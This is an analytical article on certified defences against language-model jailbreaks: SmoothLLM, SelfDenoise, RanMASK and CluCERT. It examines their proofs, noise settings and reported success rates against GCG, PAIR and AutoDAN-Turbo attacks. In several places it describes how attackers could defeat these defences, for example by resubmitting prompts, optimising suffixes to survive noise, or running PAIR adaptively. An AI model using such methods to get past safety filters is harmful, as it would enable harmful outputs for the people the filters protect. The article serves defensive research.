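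When most copies fail to break the attack, voting over more of them makes the defence less likely to succeed. This happens at k = 10, where the defence's success probability would be 63% with two copies but only 34% with ten. Robey and colleagues plotted their guarantee for k = 2, 5 and 8, which are all below the value at which the success probability drops at 10% noise.

The probability also applies to a single attempt, because SmoothLLM draws new noise each time. At k = 8, it stops a prompt 99% of the time, but an attacker who submits the same prompt 100 times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

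The proof also assumes, without stating it, that SmoothLLM's changes to the request G do not affect the outcome. The definition of k-instability concerns prompts in which G is intact, but SmoothLLM alters about seven characters of it in this example. These changes may well help the defence, since a garbled request is harder to answer, but a misspelt keyword could also make the chatbot less likely to recognise the request as harmful.

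### A condition the defender cannot check

The erase-and-check theorem covers every suffix up to a given length, whereas SmoothLLM's formula covers only suffixes that stop working after k changes, and its result depends on k. The defender cannot determine k from the prompt alone. Measuring it would require locating the suffix and testing many altered versions of it against the chatbot, but a defender who could locate the suffix could delete it instead.

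The attacker has more control. GCG searches for a string that works exactly as written and does not select for one that still works after random character changes, but an attacker could add that requirement. If the search then produced a suffix with k = 12, the defence in the table would go from near-certain success to almost certain failure, and the defender would see no difference in the incoming text.

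SmoothLLM's theorem does not cover a rephrased jailbreak, because it has no suffix whose characters can be counted. Whether noise stops such a prompt has to be tested experimentally, and Pratap and colleagues later ran an experiment that included role-play.

### Fitting the assumption to data

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really fail at a fixed number of changes. They generated GCG and PAIR prompts from 500 harmful requests, altered a growing number of characters, and recorded how often Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B still complied. The success rate did not drop to zero at any threshold. It fell along a curve of the form

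ASR(i) = a · e^(−b·i) + c,

where i is the number of altered characters and c is a floor below which the success rate does not go. The curve has a natural explanation. If a suffix depends on a few critical characters, and each random change has the same chance of hitting one, the share of suffixes that escape damage shrinks by a constant factor with each change. The floor represents attacks that survive anyway.

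These values follow from the constants that Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted for GCG on Llama 2.

| Altered characters | Success rate, swap noise | Success rate, patch noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 19% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |

Scattered changes work better than a block of the same size, which can miss the critical characters entirely.

To accommodate such curves, Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if an altered copy still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε, given that at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Setting ε to zero recovers the requirement that every such change defeats the attack. The new condition refers to the whole altered copy, so it also covers the noise in the request that the original proof passed over. For swap noise it gives the bound

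α ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ (i from k to min(M, m_S)) C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

which then goes into the same formula for the DSP. The bound gives the defence no credit for copies with fewer than k changes, though many of those break the attack too. On the other hand, it counts the characters that the noise selects, including the one in a hundred that a random draw leaves the same.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of an organisation that wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time, so it accepts ε = 0.05. On the swap curve, the attack success rate falls below 5% at six altered characters, so k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% noise, they recommend ten copies. By their own bound, ten is more than enough. Since α is at least 0.929, two copies already give 99.5% and ten give 99.998%.

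With patch noise, the same organisation could not get down to 5%. The fitted floor is 4.3%, so the curve reaches 5% only at 28 altered characters, and the defence alters only 24. If an attack's floor lies above ε, no value of k is enough. For PAIR, Kumarappan and Mehrotra report a slower decline and a higher floor than for GCG, so a defender would need a larger k, more copies or a higher ε. They attribute the difference to PAIR's reliance on meaning, which a few wrong letters rarely destroy. The bound also requires a suffix length, so it is unclear what it would mean for PAIR.

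Using an average success rate as ε is also a problem, because the formula assumes that each copy of a given prompt has at most a 5% chance of remaining jailbroken. The average could be 5% because the alterations always disable 95% of suffixes and never disable the rest. The defence would then stop 95% of attacks whether it used one copy or many. Justifying the figure of 99.998% would require measuring ε separately for each suffix.

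A new attack can have a different curve, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra state that the constants hold only for the model and attack on which they were fitted. Their threat model excludes an attacker who adapts the suffix to the particular noise draws. If an attack survived half of all sufficiently altered copies, the same bound would fall from 99.998% to about 60%. The defender would discover this only after collecting examples of the attack and refitting the curve. The revision provides a forecast for known attacks, with more realistic inputs than a fixed k.

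### How it did against GCG and PAIR

In tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2, using swap noise and more than six copies. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna had worked on 28.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 24.9% of requests to Google's PaLM-2, and SmoothLLM brought those rates below 1% too. For these comparisons, they tried five noise levels and six copy counts and plotted the best result for each model, whereas a defender has to choose the settings before the attack arrives.

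With only two copies and 10% swap noise, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. The tie rule explains part of this drop, because with two copies the attack has to succeed on both.

Results for PAIR were weaker. The next table shows attack success rates on the JailbreakBench behaviours, with ten copies and 5% noise. The perplexity filter is a much simpler defence that rejects a prompt if a language model assigns its wording too low a probability.

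| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, a larger reduction than the filter achieved, but close to half of the attacks on Vicuna still worked. The two defences were about equally good against GCG, which succeeded on average 0.5% of the time against the filter and 0.75% against SmoothLLM. A defender could therefore get similar protection against attacks with gibberish suffixes by checking the prompt's fluency once instead of running the chatbot ten times.

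In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), Lin, Niu and colleagues repeated the comparison with AdvBench requests. SmoothLLM again kept GCG's success rate below 1% on Llama 2, but 8.6% of GCG attacks still worked on Vicuna. Qwen2.5, a later open model, was harder to break without the defence and gained much less from it, with GCG's success rate falling from 19.4% to 12.0%. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 52% on Vicuna and from 56% to 34% on GPT-3.5. The rate for AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines different jailbreak strategies, fell less, from 80% to 52% on Vicuna and from 64% to 56% on GPT-3.5.

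The claims for SmoothLLM have become more modest. In a June 2024 revision of their paper, Robey and colleagues presented it as the state of the art against GCG, PAIR and two other attacks. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they claimed only that it improved robustness.

### An attack aimed at the defence

Most of these results use prompts optimised against an undefended chatbot. Robey and colleagues also tried to attack SmoothLLM itself. GCG cannot attack it directly, because GCG needs to calculate how a small change to the suffix affects the output, and the random choices and the vote make that calculation impossible. Robey and colleagues prove this formally for GCG, but the proof does not cover attacks that work without such calculations.

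Robey and colleagues therefore built a substitute for SmoothLLM that GCG could attack. It averages over many altered copies of a prompt, but alters whole tokens instead of characters. Altering characters leaves the copies with different numbers of tokens, so their gradients cannot be added together. The researchers optimised suffixes against this substitute, then tried them on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies. The new suffixes did no better than ordinary ones.

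This is useful evidence that SmoothLLM resists one adaptive attack, but the substitute replaces tokens rather than characters and leaves the request unchanged, whereas SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. The suffix might fail only because it was trained to withstand a different kind of noise from SmoothLLM's.

PAIR requires no gradients, so an attacker can run it directly against the defended chatbot. When Lin and colleagues did so, PAIR's success rate was 60% on Vicuna and 40% on GPT-3.5, a modest increase over the already high rates of 52% and 34% for reused prompts.

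### What the noise costs

With SmoothLLM, the model answers a damaged version of every prompt, including harmless ones. Robey and colleagues measured the effect on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning in which the model chooses between two answers. Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence; random guessing would score about 50%. Its scores under SmoothLLM were as follows.

| Noise level | Copies | Swap noise | Patch noise |
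|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 63.0% | 66.2% |
| 2% | 20 | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| 5% | 2 | 55.1% | 58.0% |
| 5% | 20 | 64.3% | 70.3% |

The main text of SmoothLLM cites Llama 2's fall from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%, both with 5% patch noise and 20 copies. Swap noise, which gave the best results against GCG, lowers Llama 2's score by twelve points at the same settings. Patch noise does less harm because it changes characters in only one place and leaves most words intact, which is also why it misses more of a suffix.

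Robey and colleagues consider the losses on two other tests, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, particularly small. That is fair at 2% noise. But at 5% noise and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on OpenBookQA drops from 33.8% to about 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. On ToxiGen, which asks whether a statement is toxic, the model scored 51.6% without the defence. Guessing would give 50%, so the score could hardly fall further.

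SmoothLLM reduces accuracy more on tasks with precise instructions. Lin and colleagues used a test in which responses must meet requirements such as being entirely in lower case. With SmoothLLM, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 19.8% on Vicuna, from 61.6% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5 and from 63.2% to 44.0% on GPT-3.5. A few altered characters can easily obscure the word that states the requirement.

The defence also multiplies the number of chatbot runs by N. A graphics processor can handle the copies together, and on an A100 the Vicuna version took about 4.2 seconds per prompt with ten copies and about 3.6 with two. Generating one GCG suffix on the same hardware took around 90 minutes. This comparison makes the defence look somewhat more efficient than it is, since an attacker can generate a suffix once and reuse it, while the operator must run the defence on every prompt from every user.

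### Answering the unaltered prompt

Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that avoids the loss of quality. They raise the voting threshold so that the outcome is 1 only if all N responses are jailbroken. If the outcome is 0, the system discards the copies' responses and answers the original prompt. They report that this variant matched the undefended chatbot on the instruction-following test at every noise level.

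The guarantee no longer holds after this change. The theorem assumes that the unaltered prompt jailbreaks the chatbot. If the attack fails on even one altered copy, the outcome is 0 and the chatbot answers the unaltered prompt, so it is jailbroken. If the attack succeeds on every copy, the system returns one of the jailbroken responses. The attack succeeds in both cases, so the defence success probability is zero for every k.

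The reported results do not fit this rule. GCG prompts worked on 58% of requests to undefended Vicuna but 0% with the variant, and PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 43%. If a system had passed the same GCG prompts to the same chatbot unaltered, their success rate should have stayed close to 58%. The GCG result would make sense if the experiment had used the reverse rule, which answers the original prompt if every copy gets a compliant answer and returns a refusal if any copy is refused.

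The reverse rule does have a guarantee, under the same assumption about the suffix. It fails only when the attack survives in all N copies, which has probability (1 − α)^N. In the example with k = 8, that would reduce the failure rate from 1% to about one in four million. However, the rule also refuses a harmless question if any of its ten garbled copies provokes a refusal. Lin and colleagues use a milder version in their defence, which answers the original question if more than half of the copies get a compliant answer and otherwise returns one of the refusals. The original DSP formula applies to this version unchanged.

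### When the judge is wrong

Every quantity in the theorem depends on the judge. A copy "breaks the attack" if the judge labels its response 0, and the defence "succeeds" if it returns a response with that label. If the judge is a list of apologetic phrases, the one-in-nine-billion figure is the chance that the user receives a response with none of those phrases, whether or not the response is harmful.

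Robey and colleagues found this out when, with four copies or fewer, the measured attack success rate was sometimes higher at 20% noise than at lower levels. They saw from the responses that the noise had made the prompts unreadable. One prompt had originally asked for a website that helps users cheat in exams, but after the noise was added, Llama 2 replied that the question consisted of unrelated words and symbols. That reply contains none of the 13 phrases, so the judge counted it as a jailbreak. They conclude that the noise should stay low enough for the prompt to keep its meaning, which puts an upper limit on q and therefore on the k that the defence can handle.

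In that experiment the error made SmoothLLM look worse than it was. It can also affect what the user receives, because the judge's labels decide the vote. Suppose six of ten copies produce confused replies, one produces real instructions and three produce refusals. The phrase list labels seven as jailbreaks, and SmoothLLM picks one of those seven at random. The user then has a one-in-seven chance of getting the instructions, although only one response in ten was harmful.

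Errors in the other direction hide real jailbreaks. For closed models, the list of phrases that mark a response as safe also includes "creativity", "legally" and "awesome coffee", so a harmful answer that uses one of them counts as a refusal. Robey and colleagues also followed each attack's inventors in choosing a judge. They used phrase lists for GCG, Llama Guard for PAIR in their main experiments, and GPT-4 for two other attacks. Chao and colleagues had found that Llama Guard missed most jailbreaks, whereas the phrase list mostly erred by flagging responses that were not jailbreaks. A low success rate for GCG is therefore more convincing than an equally low one for PAIR under Llama Guard.

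## SelfDenoise: certificates for text classification, tests on jailbreaks

SelfDenoise hides whole words in copies of the prompt and has the chatbot repair each copy before answering, whereas SmoothLLM has the chatbot answer the damaged prompts directly. SelfDenoise's certificates come from RanMASK, an older text classification method that Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) presented in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*.

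### Votes on texts with hidden words

RanMASK keeps a few randomly chosen words of a text and replaces the rest with a mask token. A classifier labels many copies masked in this way, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Zeng and colleagues took BERT and RoBERTa, language models pretrained to predict masked words, and fine-tuned them on masked texts.

Unlike SAFER and other methods that rely on word lists, RanMASK lets the attacker replace a word with anything, including a misspelling, and limits only how many words change. Its perturbation set contains every text of the same length within a given Hamming distance, counted in words.

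The proof follows Levine and Feizi (2019), who hid random pixels of images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Let a text have n words, of which s stay visible in each copy, and let an attacker change d words. If the mask hides all the changed words, the original and the altered text produce the same copy, so the classifier gives both the same label. There are C(n, s) ways to choose the visible words, and C(n − d, s) of them avoid every changed word. The share of copies that can change their vote is therefore at most

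Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

In the worst case, all of these copies switch from the winning label to another. If p is the lower bound on the winning label's share, that label keeps its majority as long as p − Δ is above one half.

A 20-word film review with two words visible in each copy has 190 possible pairs of visible words. If the attacker changes five words, 105 pairs avoid all of them, so Δ is 0.447. If the attacker changes six, only 91 pairs do, and Δ is 0.521. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval for p is 0.996. Subtracting 0.447 leaves 0.549, which is above 0.5, while subtracting 0.521 leaves 0.475, so the radius is 5.

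Ten unanimous votes show only that p is at least 0.69. Changing one word can lower p by 0.1, which leaves 0.59, but changing two can lower it by 0.195, which leaves slightly less than one half, so the radius is 1. The next table extends the example to other numbers of visible words.

| Visible words, out of 20 | Mask rate | Largest shift from one changed word | Radius with 1,000 unanimous votes | Radius with 10 unanimous votes |
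|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.10 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.20 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 70% | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 30% | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Zeng and colleagues use a one-sided bound, which is slightly less conservative. At 95% confidence, it raises the radius for ten votes and two visible words from 1 to 2.

For a single changed word, Δ is s/n, the chance that the word is visible. A certificate for even one word therefore requires a mask rate above 50%. With 14 of 20 words visible, one changed word can move the vote by 0.7, and using more copies does not help. A shift this large can actually happen. If a word fools the classifier wherever it appears, it will fool 70% of the copies.

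High mask rates leave the classifier few words to read, which hurts accuracy more on some tasks than on others, as Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in the journal version of the RanMASK paper. They tested RanMASK on AG News, where the classifier sorts news items into four topics, and on SST-2, where it labels sentences from film reviews positive or negative. With 90% of the words hidden, it classified 91.1% of the news items correctly. On SST-2 its accuracy was 92.4% at a mask rate of 30%, 83.3% at 70% and 49.6% at 90%, which is no better than guessing. They explain that a news item contains many words that reveal its topic, whereas the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one or two.

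### A tighter bound that is no longer a proof

Levine and Feizi assume that every copy showing a changed word had voted for the winning label. Zeng and colleagues observe that some of these copies may have voted for another label already, and an attacker cannot take away votes that the label never had. Let β be the share of these copies that voted for the winning label on the original text. The attacker can then remove at most βΔ of the vote, and the condition becomes

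p − βΔ > 1/2.

This theorem is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen positions. When enough words change, this average is very close to the label's overall share of the vote, so they used that share in place of β in all their certificates.

An attacker chooses positions for their effect on the classification, not at random. If "love" is the only word of praise in a review, the attacker will change it. Nearly all the copies that show this word are classified as positive, so β is close to 1 for that choice even if the share of positive classifications across all copies is much lower.

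The shortcut can certify too much. Suppose 152 of the 190 pairs in the 20-word review vote positive, a share of 80%. Changing four words affects 70 pairs, so Δ is 0.368. Replacing β by 0.8 gives 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.505, just enough to certify four changes. But if all 70 of those pairs had voted positive, the attacker could flip them all, leaving 82 positive votes, or 43%, and changing the label. With β set to 1, the certificate correctly covers only three changes. The shortcut has no effect when the vote is unanimous and extends the radius most when the vote is divided.

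The radii that Zeng and colleagues report also seem to be one word too large. They state that over half of the AG News texts are certified against any five changed words, and over half of the SST-2 sentences against any two. Their printed procedure raises the radius until the test fails, then returns the value that failed instead of the last one that passed. Their SST-2 results also include a median radius of 1 at mask rates of 20% to 40%, which the theorem rules out. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran RanMASK again for *CERT-ED*, a paper on certificates that also cover inserted and deleted words. On AG News they found median radii of 2, 4 and 4 at mask rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, compared with 3, 5 and 5 in Zeng and colleagues' results. The same correction would reduce the SST-2 result from two words to one.

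Both problems may also affect later work. *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence, uses the same substitute for β and reports a median radius of 1 on AG News at a mask rate of 10%. If the masked copies used in its vote each keep 90% of the words, one changed word could change the predictions for 90% of them.

### Filling the gaps

RanMASK works best with a classifier trained on masked texts. Operators often cannot train large language models this way, because training is expensive and many models are available only through a company's servers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed SelfDenoise for this situation in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) added the jailbreak experiments in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*.

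SelfDenoise adds one step between hiding the words and classifying the copy. Suppose the review is "The plot is thin but the acting is a joy", and one copy hides "thin" and the "is" before "a joy". The model first receives the copy with an instruction to fill each gap so that the sentence reads naturally. It might write "The plot is weak but the acting was a joy". In a separate run, the same model classifies this sentence as positive or negative. Later work, such as CluCERT, swaps words for synonyms instead of hiding them.

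The proof still holds with the extra step because the model fills the gaps using only the masked copy. The theorem places no conditions on the classifier, so filling and classifying can count as one larger classifier that takes masked text as its input. If masks cover all of an attacker's changes, this larger classifier receives the same input as before the attack and gives the same vote, or the same probability of each vote if the filling involves chance. The argument would fail if the model had access to the full prompt while filling the gaps, because the changed words could then influence what it wrote.

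The certificate also remains valid when the model guesses wrong. If the model turns "The acting is a joy" into "The acting is a bore", that copy is labelled negative, which lowers p and shrinks the certified radius. SelfDenoise can enlarge certificates only by helping the model label more copies correctly.

When most of the words are missing, the model tends to invent a sentence with a different meaning, so SelfDenoise fills the gaps only when the mask rate is below 70%. At 70% and above, it deletes the mask markers and passes on the remaining words. The same proof applies, because deleting the markers also depends only on the masked copy.

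### Certified accuracy on reviews and news

Zhang et al. and Ji et al. tested SelfDenoise with Alpaca, an open instruction-following model. Its certified accuracy was higher than RanMASK's on both SST-2 and AG News at every level tested, from 1% to 10% of words changed. At 5%, the gain was 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These must be relative gains, because with 100 test texts per task, an absolute difference would be a whole number of percentage points. A gain of 26.3% could mean a rise from 19 certified texts to 24, or from 38 to 48.

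A typical SST-2 sentence has about 19 words, so 4% of it is less than one word, and a certificate against changes to 4% of its words covers no changes. For each percentage of changed words, Ji and colleagues chose the mask rate that worked best on validation texts. On SST-2, this rate was 20% or 30% for changes of up to 4% and rose to 70% for changes of 5%, which is one word in a 20-word sentence. On AG News, whose texts average about 40 words, the mask rate rose to 70% for changes of 3%.

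In a typical text, then, every certificate that covers at least one changed word used a mask rate of 70% or more. At those rates SelfDenoise deletes the mask markers, so filling the gaps does not contribute to the result. The gain over RanMASK is probably because Alpaca handles sentence fragments better than sentences full of markers. Alpaca also had no training on masked text, which put RanMASK at a disadvantage in this comparison.

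A defender who deletes words anyway could use a stronger theorem from *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced certificates based on random deletion. It proves that, for the same vote share, deletion gives a tighter bound on word substitutions than masking does. Huang and colleagues extended the method to tasks with more than two labels, and their certificates also cover insertions and deletions.

Certifying one text took 500 masked copies. When SelfDenoise fills in the masked words, it runs the model twice on each copy, once to fill them in and once to classify the result, for a total of 1,000 runs per text. Both papers name running time as the method's main limitation.

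### Misspellings and synonyms

Ji and colleagues also attacked the defended classifiers with two programs, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which mainly misspell selected words. The programs could change at most 10% of the words in each text. These tests used 200 texts per task and a mask rate of 5%. The table gives the clean accuracy and the accuracy under each attack.

| Task and defence | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
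|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| SST-2, SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| SST-2, RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| SST-2, SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| AG News, Alpaca alone | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| AG News, SAFER | 83.0% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| AG News, RanMASK | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| AG News, SelfDenoise | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

SelfDenoise did best under both attacks and lost almost no clean accuracy. It beat every alternative by at least 11.5 points on AG News, but on SST-2 under TextBugger it beat SAFER by only three sentences out of 200.

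None of these figures is a certificate, because a mask rate of 5% is too low to certify robustness to even one changed word. Ji and colleagues chose 5% because low mask rates gave the best accuracy under attack on their validation texts, but the certificates needed a mask rate of 70% or more.

Zeng and colleagues had warned that tests of voting defences at low mask rates can mislead. Attack programs such as DeepWordBug try small changes and keep the ones that lower the classifier's confidence in the right label. If nearly every masked copy votes the same way, a small change doesn't move the vote, so the program has no signal to guide its search. Zeng and colleagues showed this on AG News with TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms. At a mask rate of 5%, RanMASK kept 68.6% accuracy when the copies voted, but only 13.2% when the system averaged their scores, which revealed the effect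 of small changes. The undefended classifier kept 5.6%.

SelfDenoise also uses voting, so part of its advantage over plain Alpaca may come from hiding this information. The comparison with RanMASK is fairer, since both defences use voting over copies with the same share of hidden words. But SelfDenoise also fills in those words, which could make its votes more unanimous and give the attacking program even less information.

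### Refusals by Vicuna

For the jailbreak tests, Ji and colleagues switched to Vicuna-13B and 50 requests from AdvBench. The defence made ten copies of each prompt, hid 5% to 30% of the words, and had Vicuna fill the gaps and answer each copy. The remaining steps followed SmoothLLM, with ChatGPT as the judge.

The jailbreak tests measured the defence success rate, the share of attack prompts that the model recognised as harmful and refused. The prompts in the table's "reused" columns had already worked on undefended Vicuna, so the rate without a defence is zero in those columns. In the last column, PAIR had 20 attempts against the defended system itself.

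| Defence and noise level | GCG, reused | PAIR, reused | PAIR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| SmoothLLM, 5% | 86% | 62% | 42% |
| SmoothLLM, 15% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM, 30% | 24% | 54% | 50% |
| RanMASK, 5% | 88% | 52% | 40% |
| RanMASK, 15% | 88% | 60% | 56% |
| RanMASK, 30% | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| SelfDenoise, 5% | 92% | 52% | 64% |
| SelfDenoise, 15% | 100% | 72% | 58% |
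| SelfDenoise, 30% | 100% | 86% | 68% |

SelfDenoise refused every reused GCG prompt at the two higher mask rates. It refused 68% of adaptive PAIR attacks, compared with 28% for undefended Vicuna. A longer attack might have succeeded more often.

In that last column, SelfDenoise refused 34 of 50 requests and RanMASK refused 33. Ji and colleagues ran each experiment once, and 34 refusals out of 50 are compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 53% to 80%. SelfDenoise's clearest advantage against adaptive PAIR is at a mask rate of 5%, where it refused 12 more requests than RanMASK. At 15%, the gap was again one request.

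The perfect score applies only to suffixes that GCG had optimised against undefended Vicuna. Ji and colleagues did not attack the defended system with GCG, which cannot optimise a suffix directly against a vote.

### Refusal and confusion

Much of SelfDenoise's lead comes from how Ji and colleagues counted confused replies. When many words were hidden or misspelt, Vicuna often answered that it had difficulty understanding the question. The researchers checked the answers by hand and counted such replies as failures of the defence. This is reasonable for a chatbot that should also help ordinary users, but a confused reply gives an attacker no harmful information.

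Ji and colleagues report the share of confused replies separately. SelfDenoise produced none, while at 30% noise SmoothLLM gave them to 76% of the reused GCG prompts and RanMASK to 14%. If every answer that was neither a refusal nor a confused reply was a jailbreak, the attack success rates at 30% noise were as follows.

| Defence | GCG, reused | PAIR, reused | PAIR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 0% | 22% | 32% |
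| RanMASK | 0% | 14% | 26% |
| SelfDenoise | 0% | 14% | 32% |

By this measure, all three defences stopped every GCG prompt, and SelfDenoise did no better than SmoothLLM against adaptive PAIR. At this noise level, filling the gaps made the model's replies more sensible but not clearly safer. At 5% noise it did make them clearly safer, because the model gave no confused replies to adaptive PAIR under any of the three defences and refused many more of the PAIR prompts with SelfDenoise.

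If filling in the masked words keeps prompts readable, it should mainly help with harmless questions, but the jailbreak experiments included none. The results on film reviews and news suggest that Alpaca loses little accuracy when 5% of the words are masked. They do not measure how well Vicuna answers open questions when 30% are masked.

Filling in masked words may also help the attacker. Ji and colleagues instructed Vicuna to preserve the "original meaning and implication" of the text. If the prompt has a gibberish suffix, filling should replace parts of the suffix with ordinary words, damaging it further. But in a role-play prompt, filling can restore the story that persuades the model, a problem that Pratap and colleagues later examined.

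### Why the theorem does not explain the refusals

Only copies in which all of the attacker's words are masked count towards the certificate. If an attacker adds a 20-word suffix to a 15-word request, a mask rate of 30% hides ten of the 35 words. No copy can hide the whole suffix, so none counts.

Yet only about one copy in 60,000 would leave the whole suffix visible. If GCG suffixes stop working when a few words are missing, nearly all the copies will produce refusals. Zeng and colleagues give this as the main idea behind RanMASK. Masking rarely leaves all the changed words visible, and only some of them are often not enough to fool the classifier. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to systems that rank search results, gives the same explanation. Neither paper's proofs use this idea, because it is an observation about how attacks behave. It is close to the assumption that Robey and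 colleagues made for SmoothLLM. An attacker could look for a suffix that works with words missing.

Using the certified settings in the jailbreak tests would not have helped much. With 90% of the words hidden, Vicuna would have to recognise a harmful request from two words of a 20-word prompt. Even if it gave the same answer for all ten copies, the two-sided bound would certify robustness to only one changed word.

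### From film reviews to harmful requests

A certificate for sentiment applies to one classifier, one text and a few replaced words. Applying the method to jailbreaks would require certifying a safety filter that labels masked requests as harmful or safe. Neither SelfDenoise paper does this, but results on ordinary tasks suggest how difficult it would be. Huang and colleagues measured the median certified radius of their deletion method on film reviews, spam and two collections of unreliable news.

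| Task | Average length in words | Deletion rate | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 2 |
| Spam (Spam-assassin) | 228 | 90% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 8 |

The radius for spam messages is three times as large as for film reviews, although the texts are about equally long and the deletion rate is the same. Huang and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas detecting fake news usually draws on features of the whole text.

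AdvBench requests are short, and their harmfulness can depend on a single word. "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" becomes harmless if the last word is changed to "cake". A majority vote cannot certify a text like this. Suppose the filter flags a copy only if the word "bomb" is visible. If the mask hides that word in at least half of the copies, the request never gets a majority for "harmful". If it hides the word less often, replacing the word changes the result. A certificate for one changed word would be undesirable here anyway, because the filter would have to flag the cake request too. The journal version of RanMASK limits its theorem to changes that preserve the meaning, but the proof does not use this limit.

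Adversarial suffixes are a further problem because, as Huang and colleagues point out, inserting even one word voids a certificate based on Hamming distance. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding a blank to the original text wherever the attacker inserts a word, so that each insertion counts as a replacement. The certificate then compares the attacked prompt with a version of the request that contains blanks, and the filter would need to flag that version too. A 15-word request with 20 blanks has 35 positions, and a 20-word suffix changes 20 of them. Even if each copy shows only one position, 57% of the copies show part of the suffix, so the unaffected copies cannot form a majority. Erase-and-check can certify a suffix of this length because it needs only one shortened version to look harmful. PAIR usually also replaces most of the words in the request, which puts its prompts even further outside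 the certified radius.

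## CluCERT: synonym replacement tested on sentiment, news and mathematics

SelfDenoise needs an extra model run for every copy of a text, and the model may fill a gap with a word that changes the meaning. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) look up synonyms instead and discard copies whose meaning has drifted. They report larger certified radii than RanMASK and SelfDenoise, with less computation. But their proof works only if the replacement for a hidden word does not depend on that word, and a synonym is always chosen based on the word it replaces.

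### From sentence to vote

The procedure has four steps.

1. A language model rates how important each word is, and only the most important words stay. In the paper's example, a 15-word sentence about an airline becomes "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers".
2. The program makes many copies of the shortened text and replaces randomly chosen words in each. Candidates come from WordNet (a dictionary of related words), from lists of words that occur in similar contexts, and from hand-picked pairs such as "movie" and "film". The program rejects candidates that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by BERT. If no candidate passes, the original word stays.
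3. A second program converts each copy into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar copies together, and drops all copies outside the largest group.
4. The chatbot labels the remaining copies, and the most common label wins.

The certificate adapts Levine and Feizi's masking bound, in which Δ is the share of copies that leave at least one changed word in place. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which is meant to reflect how often such a copy actually changes its label. The label is certified if

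p − r > 2γΔ,

where p is the lower bound on the winning label's vote share and r is the upper bound on the runner-up's. A γ below 1 allows more changed words for the same vote.

### The reported results

Wang and colleagues calculated certificates for GPT-3.5 on SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They took 2,000 examples from each dataset and made 1,000 copies of each. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words. RanMASK and SelfDenoise used the same word-selection step as CluCERT.

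| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering adds only about a tenth of a word to the radius, and more than half of the gain over SelfDenoise comes from the synonyms. The radii also vary a lot between texts. On SST-2 and GSM8K, their standard deviation is at least as large as their average.

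For the attack tests, Wang and colleagues switched to Vicuna and used the two misspelling programs that Ji and colleagues had used for SelfDenoise.

| Task and defence | Clean accuracy | TextBugger success | DeepWordBug success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, RanMASK | 84.2% | 52.3% | 47.4% |
| SST-2, SelfDenoise | 90.4% | 44.6% | 35.7% |
| SST-2, CluCERT | 91.0% | 41.3% | 31.2% |
| AG News, RanMASK | 82.3% | 47.1% | 42.6% |
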